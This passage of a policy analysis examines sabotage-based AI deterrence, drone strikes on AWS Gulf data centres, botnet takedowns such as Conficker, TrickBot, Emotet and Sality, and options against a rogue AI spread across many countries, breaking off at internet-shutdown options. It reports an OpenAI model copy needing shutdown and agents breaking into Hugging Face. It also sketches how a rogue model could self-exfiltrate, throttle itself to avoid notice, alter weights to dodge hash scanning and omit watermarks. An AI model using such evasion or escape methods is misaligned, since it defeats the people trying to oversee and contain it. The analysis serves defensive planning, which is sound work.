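Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, build partly on the RAND commentary. They point out that a country can see nuclear missiles coming, whereas AI development may be hard to observe and harder to interpret. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but the picture doesn't show whether the chips inside are answering customers or training a more powerful model. Even a spy who knows exactly what a company is training may misjudge what the finished system will be able to do. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

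Oscar Delaney was more optimistic about spying when he re-examined the argument on his own in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which considers the case of China watching an American project. He expects China to follow American AI closely, and doubts that American companies' security could prevent it. His reservations are mostly about what China would conclude. Many influential people there doubt that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is harder than stealing documents about it. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

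That may be too high, because OpenAI badly misread the evidence about its own agents before the break-in at Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service with the same records would have had to understand them better than OpenAI did.

MAIM also depends on rivals' spies being able to penetrate AI companies. Delaney accepts the awkward consequence that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want those companies to reach the highest of five commonly used security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company would therefore need security good enough to stop a criminal gang but not a superpower's intelligence service. Many companies may be in that position now, but deliberately keeping them there would be strange, especially since a rival that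 copied the weights could lose them to somebody else.

Inspections avoid this problem because the two sides can agree on what the inspectors may see. But the rival has to let the inspectors in, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade it to do so.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's war with the United States and Israel provided the first substantial evidence of how physical attacks affect commercial data centres. Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck facilities of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure. Both countries host American military bases.

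The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, reports details from an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. At the worst-hit site in Dubai, 14 racks of servers were out of service, the strike had affected five more, and cooling had failed. The document lists only an indirect hit and a smaller fire at the second site, which doesn't quite match AWS's public statement.

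About 60 AWS services went down at first, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), as well as ride-hailing, food delivery and business software (*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*). The US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude but did not disclose whether the attack had interrupted its work. The documented harm therefore fell on civilian customers.

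AWS had designed the region to survive the loss of a building by dividing it into three "availability zones", separate sites that back each other up. The strikes disabled two of the three at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated recovery plans that relied on the zones to cover for each other. Centrum.cz notes that the zones of an AWS region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other. That distance protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a war in which several sites can be hit.

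On 30 April AWS said that its UAE cloud region would take several months to recover. It had stopped billing there, and its status page still listed 37 disrupted services, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports another disruption in Bahrain in late March. In April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

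In September AWS gave up on recovering some customers' data. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) describes permanent losses of data that customers had stored only in the affected locations, which were one UAE zone and all of Bahrain. AWS continued work on the other two UAE zones. As of 26 October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, it still could not restore service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

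AWS said most customers in both regions had moved before the losses became permanent, but it gave no figure. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day.

The strikes support one part of the case for MAIM by showing that a few drones can disable ordinary data centres for months. But these were general-purpose cloud sites, and there is no public report that the strikes interrupted the training of a leading AI model. An AI developer with copies of its work elsewhere would be in Careem's position if it could find enough chips.

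### How far an attack sets back a training run

A developer that loses a data centre in the middle of training doesn't have to start again, because training software regularly saves a checkpoint containing the weights and the other numbers it needs to resume. Developers save checkpoints even when there is no threat of sabotage, because parts often fail in a group of many thousands of chips.

A checkpoint of this kind is larger than the finished model. With a common training method it takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model of one trillion parameters. On the 10-gigabit link used in the earlier example, a copy takes

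14 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 11,200 seconds,

which is just over three hours. A developer can therefore send a fresh copy to another country several times a day.

Suppose that an attack destroys the site when the run has 30 days left, and the newest copy elsewhere is six hours old. The developer has to repeat six hours of work, so it has 30.25 days of training left at the old speed. If it can still use a fraction f of its former computing power, and training slows in proportion, then

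delay = 30.25 ÷ f − 30 days.

| Computing power the developer can still use | Delay |
|---|---|
| All of it, at a second site | 6 hours |
| Half | About a month |
| A quarter | About three months |
| A tenth | About nine months |

These figures leave out the time to set up the new site and assume the developer gets no more chips. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI by at least six months. To cause that delay in this example, the attack would have to leave the developer with about a seventh of its computing power.

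An earlier attack causes a longer delay. At the very start of a 90-day training run, cutting the developer's computing power to a third would be enough to delay the model by six months. But that is also when the attacker knows least about what the model will be able to do.

The developer's main difficulty is finding a second site. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says training can use more than 100,000 accelerators, and few places have that many. A large company could take chips from its customers, which would cost it revenue but might allow the training run to continue. Wildeford and Delaney also expect better methods of training across several data centres. Splitting a run this way is difficult because its chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but a developer that expected an attack might accept slower training.

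A government could also try to protect its data centres. MAIM's proponents argue that burying a large data centre would take years longer and cost much more, and that a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Delaney adds that even a successful effort to protect American projects might give China time to catch up. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could quickly protect a whole AI industry, but a government might still decide to protect one important site.

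The UAE seems to be considering two ways to protect its data centres from attack. It may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to EnterpriseAM, though the plan is not final. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is also considering underground sites. If other governments respond to attacks in the same way, each attack will make the next one less effective.

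Covert sabotage could be harder to recover from than the destruction of a building. If a developer learns that someone has tampered with a model, it has to work out which checkpoints came before the tampering. Delaney notes that China might only need to claim it had tampered with a model, since the American government might then hesitate to trust the model with military work.

### When the model is already trained

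Destroying a training site does not stop a finished model whose weights are also stored elsewhere. Kimi K2, for example, needs only 16 accelerators to run. Even with access to its own storage, OpenAI took ten days in July to shut down the last copy it found of its own model. A foreign military would have to find the copies without that access, and some might be in countries outside the dispute.

An attack could still limit how many copies run at once. This matters because the main concern behind MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation helps to build a better one. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, evidently by someone who helped devise MAIM, describes thousands of AIs working on fully automated research. Destroying much of their computing power would slow that research.

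A rival's AI research agents may not need a very large site. A thousand installations of Kimi K2 would use 16,000 accelerators and about 20 megawatts, and each installation can run many agents at the same time. The rival could spread the installations over dozens of ordinary data centres. The research would also need chips for experiments, perhaps many more than the agents use, so an attacker would do better to concentrate on the chips used for experiments.

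### Choosing when to act

An attacker therefore has to act before the recursion has produced a model worth copying. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja define the recursion as "fully autonomous" research, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. In the comment, one of MAIM's authors proposes this as a red line that would justify sabotage, and says a recursion would probably take months, which would give rivals time to notice it and interfere.

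The line at fully autonomous AI research is unclear. A company could keep one employee to approve experiments that AI systems had designed and carried out, and say truthfully that its research was not fully autonomous. The work might go almost as fast as it would without the employee. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a state can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to provoke an attack.

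Delaney's partial answer is that an unclear line can still deter. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is presumably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. Minor sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. This works better if the rival can correct a mistake. If a recursion took only a few months, a state that waited for a reply to its first warning might not have time for a second.

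*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, examines the conditions for deterrence. It describes a 2023 proposal by MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for an international moratorium on advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. According to the essay, such a scheme assumes that there is some level of progress that outsiders can watch for and interrupt, and that interrupting it there prevents AI from becoming smarter than people.

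This is a reason for MAIM to set the threshold for sabotage well before the recursion. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would be easier to check than a limit on how independently an AI does research. But it would forbid many harmless projects, and the states enforcing it would have to obey it too.

Wildeford and Delaney mention another reason for China to wait. It may be able to steal the weights of an American model, and then it would have less need to attack. The second comment under their article, which also defends MAIM, argues that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. This may be true if China mainly fears American power, but if it fears that the model will escape human control, a second copy in China makes matters worse.

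### Threats between nuclear powers

Iran attacked data centres in countries without nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun. A state that wanted to stop an American or Chinese project would probably have to start the fighting itself.

Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of retaliation could make the threat unconvincing. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, under which the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even the third step on MAIM's ladder could be extremely dangerous. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, they could keep building.

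Delaney puts the chance at about 60% that China would act if it expected to lose nearly all its power, and again at 60% that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these by his earlier figure gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are personal judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If each were ten percentage points higher, the answer would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

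He extends the ladder to attacks with nuclear weapons, including one high in the atmosphere to damage electronics. He thinks China would be less likely to take each further step, but that escalating gradually could show it was serious. That would help because, as he notes, China has issued many "final warnings" with little result.

The lower steps, such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage, are safer only while they work. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on these two, but AI companies have strong reasons to improve their defences against them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if the companies succeeded, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable. A government that had counted on a cyberattack might find during a crisis that its only options were a missile strike or doing nothing.

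Covert sabotage also makes it harder to know whom to blame. The second commenter rightly says that a state can usually identify who fired a missile at a data centre. But training runs and power supplies also fail by accident, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary fault for it. It may also blame the wrong country. Delaney suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less chance of competing. If Russia did this and the United States blamed China, MAIM could start the war it was meant to prevent. And if the victim never discovers the sabotage, it doesn't learn what AI development its rivals will act to stop.

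Americans are also thinking about attacking Chinese projects. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, recommends a scenario exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might stop China from building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The options to consider include military strikes on data centres. The report also warns that such AI may arrive gradually and unobservably, so the exercise might have to start with officials disagreeing about whether there was anything to stop.

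Iran's threats have had little visible effect on construction. In late March its Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, and in October the speaker of its parliament again threatened those who supply AI companies working against Iran. EnterpriseAM reports that insurance costs have risen sharply but work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued. Iran had shown that it would attack, so the companies can't have thought it was bluffing. They may have expected the fighting to end, or decided that the likely profit was worth the risk.

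### Protecting people near the target and people who use it

Building data centres in remote places would reduce the number of people killed in an attack, and might therefore make retaliation less likely. But it would not protect distant customers from losing service. The strikes in the Gulf disrupted banking and payments because AWS hosted them in the same facilities as everything else, and this would have happened even if the buildings had been in the desert.

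A state that wanted to limit this harm would have to separate the work as well as the buildings, with large training runs in one place and computing for banks and hospitals in another. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised AI infrastructure as one way to support MAIM. Cloud companies would lose some flexibility, because they like to move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. A rival could also see more clearly what to attack, so a government that didn't trust the arrangement would have a reason to mix the two again.

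### Making attacks matter less

The second comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article says states might have to keep their AI projects deliberately vulnerable, for instance by putting their chips in a few known places and limiting their protection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly finds that a stable system of threats would need each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it. If one country protected its data centres first, it could threaten its rival without much fear of retaliation.

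RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would rather make data centres hard to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. An enemy would then gain less from attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from falling behind. They say the strategy does not try to slow progress towards advanced AI.

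Making data centres resilient to foreign attack is a good answer for someone who mainly fears a war over AI. But it also makes them harder for outsiders to shut down when their owner has lost control of the AI, so it is a poor answer for someone who expects the AI itself to be dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two countries, which might help with both dangers if each side could check that the other kept its word.

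The United States and China were a long way from agreeing on inspections in 2026. Their presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The channel could be useful well before any agreement on inspections, because a government whose largest training run had failed for no obvious reason could at least ask the other whether it was responsible.

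## Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of compromised computers that one operator directs, usually to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic. The computers are in the homes and offices of people who don't know they are infected, which makes them harder to locate than a data centre. Police and security companies have spent some twenty years trying to shut botnets down. There is no public case of anyone trying to find and shut down a large AI model running across strangers' machines, so botnets are the best available guide to how such an attempt might go.

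### How a botnet gets its orders

Most infected computers sit behind a router or firewall that blocks connections from outside, so the malware on them connects to a command server every few minutes or hours to fetch the operator's latest orders. These may be to attack an address or install another program.

To connect, the malware needs the server's address. If the operator writes a fixed numeric address into it, they lose the botnet when they lose the server. A domain name is more flexible because the operator can point it at a new server. But the registry, the organisation that keeps the list of names under an ending such as .com, can take the name away. Some malware gets round this by using a formula to generate a new list of names from each day's date. The operator uses the same formula to register one of the names in advance, then waits for the infected computers to reach it.

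In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected machines pass orders to one another without a command server. Operators can also combine several channels. Glassworm, which the security company CrowdStrike took down in May 2026, received orders through a blockchain, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events and ordinary servers. According to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products*, CrowdStrike had to cut all four at once, because the operators could have rebuilt through any channel left open.

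Defenders can seize a botnet's command servers, usually with a court order or the hosting company's help. They can also have a registry redirect the botnet's domain name to their own machine, called a sinkhole. Infected computers then connect to the sinkhole, which sends no orders and records their addresses so that someone can warn the owners. Both methods cut off the operator's orders but leave the malware on the infected computers. Removing it is harder because the computers belong to other people.

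### Conficker, 2009

Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Its first two versions, A and B, each produced about 250 domain names a day. Researchers worked out how each version generated its names soon after it appeared, and began buying the names before the operator could. According to Microsoft's *The story of Conficker* (2009), they couldn't keep this up because buying 500 names a day cost thousands of dollars and would have had to continue indefinitely.

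The defenders needed the registries' help because registries could block domain names without buying them. The Conficker Working Group began as an e-mail list of nine people and had more than 30 member organisations when it went public on 12 February 2009, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009). The group pointed many of the domain names at sinkholes. CAIDA, a research centre that measures internet traffic, notes that anyone who registers a few of the names can use the visits to study the worm's spread. But the defenders could not use the sinkholes to make the worm delete itself, because Conficker accepted only files signed with its author's private key.

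On 4 March researchers discovered a new version, which the group called Conficker C. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that it would produce 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, starting on 1 April. Most of those endings belonged to individual countries. The Conficker Working Group (2010) recalls having less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

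The operator needed only one of those names, but one name would not have reached many machines. Each infected computer tried just 500 of the day's 50,000, so the chance that it would try a particular name was

500 ÷ 50,000 = 1%.

An operator who managed to register one domain name a day despite the defenders would have reached only about a quarter of the machines directly after a month. A few mistakes by the registries would therefore not have given the operator direct contact with most of the botnet.

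They didn't keep the operator out completely. Nearly a million computers moved from the older versions to C, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*, and machines with C could also pass files to one another over a peer-to-peer network. *Conficker Summary and Review*, by ICANN, which coordinates domain names, lists another version, E, which became active in April on computers that already had the worm. E removed itself in May but left the peer-to-peer network in place.

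The Conficker working group considers preventing the botnet's author from gaining control of it to be its biggest success. That is fair in that nobody used Conficker for the enormous attack many people feared, but somebody did install new software on part of the botnet.

The protection lasted only as long as the registries kept blocking names, which they were still doing when the group reported in June 2010. Millions of computers still had the worm. Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward, but the group contained the botnet without an arrest or a general clean-up.

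### TrickBot, 2020

*Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) put the size of the TrickBot botnet at more than a million computers. Its operators used them to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Experts considered TrickBot a major threat to the November 2020 US presidential election.

On 22 September, Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercriminals, noticed somebody interfering with the TrickBot botnet. Infected computers were receiving a false configuration that listed their own address as the command server's. The Washington Post later reported, citing four unnamed officials, that US Cyber Command was conducting an operation against TrickBot.

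Microsoft openly joined the effort on 12 October, announcing in *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) that a federal court in Virginia had granted an order to halt TrickBot's operations. Six days later, it had eliminated 94% of the botnet's critical infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that this was 120 of 128 servers, made up of 62 of the 69 that Microsoft and its partners first identified and 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add.

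That percentage is a share of servers, and an infected computer needs only one that works. SecurityWeek noted that the operators at first seemed largely unaffected, with a relatively small share of the computers cut off. In about a week, they had also tried to add almost as many servers as they had started with. But Microsoft got faster, and by 20 October Intel 471 found that newly observed servers could not respond to infected computers.

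TrickBot survived its takedown. In March 2021 CISA and the FBI warned of a new round of TrickBot phishing e-mails, and that November TrickBot helped another botnet recover. Police arrested two of its developers in 2021, one in the United States and one in South Korea, but the rest kept working. The operators abandoned the botnet themselves in early 2022, after many of its leading developers had gone to work for the Conti ransomware gang.

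Microsoft's main concern was the election, however, so a few weeks of disruption were worthwhile. Intel 471 thought a lasting result would require defenders to remove the malware from infected computers on a large scale while also acting against the servers and the operators. It expected the operators to infect new computers easily even if defenders cleaned every infected one.

### Emotet, 2021

The Emotet takedown soon tested that prediction, because the police did clean the infected computers. Emotet's operators sold access to these machines so that other criminals could install their own malware. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced on 27 January 2021 that authorities from eight countries had taken control of Emotet's infrastructure. The infrastructure consisted of several hundred servers, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

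Taking control of the servers let the police do more than switching them off would have. Riehle's *EMOTET Disrupted* describes how they redirected infected machines to police infrastructure. German police then used the botnet's update system to send out a replacement file, which cut the malware's contact with its operators and uninstalled it on 25 April. The ability to install software on every infected machine makes a botnet dangerous, but here it also let the police clean computers they could never have visited.

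Removing Emotet from infected computers raised a legal problem that seizing a server does not, because the police were changing software on computers in many countries without the owners' consent. A faulty uninstaller could also have damaged those computers, including any in hospitals.

Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, about nine and a half months after the seizure, when researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot downloading a new version of it. The clean-up had forced the operators to build a new botnet, but they still had the source code and could distribute it through TrickBot, which had survived a takedown the previous year. Ukrainian police had identified two participants and raided a home, but evidently enough skilled people remained free to rebuild Emotet.

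The source code is a stock, like an AI model's weights. The police removed the running copies, but one surviving copy of the source code was enough to make more.

### Takedowns in 2026

Malware can be hard to remove when it comes with the device. On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced action against a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Google says their Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, built in the malware and sold access to criminals. Some buyers used the boxes for advertising fraud, and others rented out the owners' home internet connections to people who wanted to hide where their traffic came from.

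Google used legal action to take down the domains and servers that controlled XCPE and more than a dozen other malware families that XCPE delivered. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that this probably also cut the criminals off from more than 10 million other devices, which their malware had reached by other routes. Google also stopped doing business with Videostrong and banned it from making certified Android devices, so fewer new infected boxes should come from their usual source.

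The boxes are still infected. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself from a protected part of the device's storage after a restart. Deleting the app therefore doesn't permanently remove the malware, and The Hacker News reports that owners cannot remove the backdoor themselves. For most of them, the practical remedy is to unplug the box and throw it away.

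Two months earlier, on 31 August, American and European authorities had disrupted Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had been running since 2003 and had no command server to seize. It had up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), but only a little over 15,000 were left. CrowdStrike, which ran the technical side, describes its method in *Peer Pressure* (2026).

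Each machine infected with Sality kept a list of others it could reach and checked every 40 minutes whether they were online. The network accepted any machine that gave the right replies, so CrowdStrike was able to join it, make infected machines drop the genuine entries from their lists, and insert its own sinkholes. The infected machines could no longer find one another or receive orders. The operator could not fix the weakness with an update, because Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and a new version would have competed with the old one for the same files.

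It is too early to know how long the effects of either operation will last. Nobody has arrested Sality's operator, and *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) leaves open whether he or she will rebuild. The case of StealC, a program that steals passwords, is less encouraging because police had to act against it twice. In June 2026 they took action against 326 servers across its network and two others, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). In November they took another 102 servers from StealC alone, as Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports. Europol's November statement mentioned no arrests, according to Infobae's *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas* (2026).

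### An AI model needs no command server

The Sality takedown also matters for AI because it left malware on the machines, which CrowdStrike warns remains active. For eight years Sality's main product had been EggJagger, a program that waits for the user to copy a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with one belonging to the criminal. EggJagger already has its instructions, so it may keep stealing even without contact with its operator.

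An AI agent could continue in the same way and carry out a much wider range of tasks. If its weights, program and hardware are in one place, it can choose its next step without outside instructions, so a sinkhole would have no orders to intercept. Defenders would have to find and stop each running copy, as OpenAI did with its own model in July 2026, but they would lack OpenAI's access to the machines and storage.

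This advantage disappears if the model is somewhere else. Suppose a rogue agent puts small programs on a million infected computers and has them all query one large model on a rented server. That server is then the botnet's command server, and it is much more conspicuous than TrickBot's were. TrickBot's operators could replace a lost server with almost any cheap machine, whereas a model like Kimi K2 would need 16 accelerators. Seizing the server would leave the programs without a model to query, unless a second copy was ready to take over.

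Arrests would help less against an AI system than they do against criminals, unless a human was assisting the system. With Emotet, the people who could rebuild the botnet were separate from the software on the infected computers. An AI that could manage its own copies would fill both roles, so any surviving copy might rebuild the network. It might also fix weaknesses like those CrowdStrike exploited in Sality. But if defenders found every copy, nobody would be left to rebuild the network.

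### Most infected computers are too small

For now, the limited hardware of infected devices is a better defence than takedowns. Botnet malware spreads so widely partly because it needs almost no memory or processing power, but Kimi K2 needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte per parameter. A cheap TV box usually has between one and four. The 1.3 million boxes in the XCPE botnet could run one copy at a useful speed only if the model were split among them, which slow home connections make very difficult.

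Smaller models need much less. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, one byte per parameter | About 1,000 GB | Two servers with 16 H200s between them |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 65 GB | One data-centre accelerator with 80 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 14 GB | A good gaming PC or laptop |
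| A model with 8 billion parameters, four bits each | About 4 GB | Many ordinary office computers |

The last of these would even be reasonably quick. To produce a token, a computer has to read essentially all the weights of such a model from memory. An office machine that reads 50 gigabytes a second could manage at most

50 ÷ 4 ≈ 12 tokens a second,

which is faster than most people type. If one in a hundred of TrickBot's million computers had been able to run a model like this, the botnet could have hosted 10,000 copies.

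Ten thousand copies of a weak model may not be very dangerous. A model of this size is much worse than a frontier model at long, difficult tasks such as breaking into a well-defended company, and adding copies doesn't fully make up for that. But small models keep improving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on a single gaming card were only about six to twelve months behind the frontier. It based this on benchmarks, which probably overstate how capable small models are. Even if the true gap is two years, scarce hardware only delays the threat. By the time a government decides how to stop a model that needs a data centre today, an equally capable one may run on a desktop computer.

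A model on a home computer would still be easier to notice than ordinary malware. The file takes up several gigabytes, and a gaming card working at full power can draw 400 watts or more and make a lot of noise. Criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers have the same problem. They often limit how hard the machine works or stop when its owner is using it, and some have gone unnoticed for months. A model could use the same methods, though it would get less done.

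Antivirus companies could also look for the weights. The simplest method is to compare a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones, but changing a single number in the weights gives the file a new fingerprint. A scanner that flagged every large model file would catch the altered copy, but it would also flag models that people had installed on purpose, so somebody would have to work out which ones to remove.

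## Plans for a rogue AI spread across many countries

A government might have only days to deal with an AI that was running in many countries, replacing its lost copies and threatening large numbers of people, whereas the police who took down Emotet could spend months preparing. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three things the United States might try alone and at short notice: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to attack the rogue system. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

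Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, deliberately assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, it can survive without human maintenance, and officials have already established that it is about to cause a catastrophe. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and any attempt to deter the AI or reason with it.

### How likely this is

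There is no public evidence that any AI system has spread like this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models' success rate on some self-replication tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Each task covers one step a model would need to take to copy itself, such as renting a server or moving files to it. The institute still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in the real world.

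A model can do well on the separate steps and still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose that escaping takes five steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

But if nobody notices the failures and the model can try ten times, the chance that at least one attempt works is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

A real defender would probably notice some of the attempts, and the others might fail for the same reason as the first. Still, the example shows why catching failed attempts matters so much.

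Models have improved since December 2025, so they probably succeed at the same tasks more often now. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed one of the harder skills an escaping model would need, though the models directing them never left OpenAI's machines. An AI that needs no human technicians is much further off.

A more limited escape is therefore more likely than Vermeer's scenario. Gruetzemacher classifies hostile systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves. His "nuisance rogue" is neither capable nor well established. A swarm of weak agents may be hard to remove simply because it is in so many places. A highly capable system that has just escaped still depends on a few machines that people can identify. He calls this short period the "self-exfiltration window". If responders miss it, they face the worst of his four cases, a capable,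 deeply embedded system that resists them.

How long the window lasts depends mostly on hardware. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take about 13 minutes to cross a fast link. If every copy made another in that time, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or a little over two hours. But at 16 accelerators each, those copies would need more than 16,000, and it is hard to see how an AI could get that many that quickly. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures, which would be most useful during this early period.

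### Data centres and personal computers

The AI would be much harder to shut down if it had spread from data centres to many personal computers. For that case, Barnett and colleagues at MIRI suggest research into electromagnetic weapons, "pervasive cyber weapons" and switching off parts of the electricity grid, a list similar to Vermeer's.

A blackout would stop desktop computers immediately and laptops within hours, but the AI's weights would still be on their disks when the power came back. A data centre with generators and fuel could keep running throughout.

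Barnett and colleagues also list some gentler measures. Software companies could find and fix security flaws in advance, and governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to help a rogue AI. The campaigns may be useful because an AI without robots would need people to install servers, or at least to rent them out. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in AI-generated text, might help investigators trace what the system writes. However, the software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, so an AI running its own copy might be able to leave it out.

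### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer asks whether the United States could destroy the electronics that a rogue AI depends on by using the fastest part of the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Such a pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits below. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation damaged several satellites.

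At its strongest, the pulse has a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. In an antenna one centimetre long, it would produce

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could permanently damage the small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field to about a tenth, and the voltage in the example to about 50. Many electronic devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help to an unpredictable extent.

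Large data centres may be better shielded than most buildings, so the pulse might do the least damage to its main targets. Vermeer thinks it could be more effective against the power grid. Hospitals and the AI's data centres would then switch to their generators, if those still worked. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off a pulse over a modern country.

A larger bomb doesn't help much, because above a certain size the field hardly gets any stronger. Exploding the bomb higher up affects a wider area but more weakly. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea. The Earth has some 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

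15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions, nearly as many as the 1,550 strategic warheads the United States could deploy under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. The explosions would also have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, which would give a surviving AI time to respond.

Without an agreement beforehand, the attack would look like a nuclear first strike, and other nuclear powers might retaliate before finding out what the missiles were for. Even if they didn't, people would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever was left of the AI.

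Electromagnetic pulse is even less attractive because the AI would be hard to find. A government that knew which data centres to hit could cut their power instead, which Vermeer expects would be better. A government that didn't know would have to damage electronics almost everywhere and hope that the AI needed them more than people did. He says that electromagnetic pulse "may not be a viable technical option".

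### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would leave the AI's existing copies running but make it harder for them to spread and work together. Vermeer looks at three ways to attempt such a shutdown.

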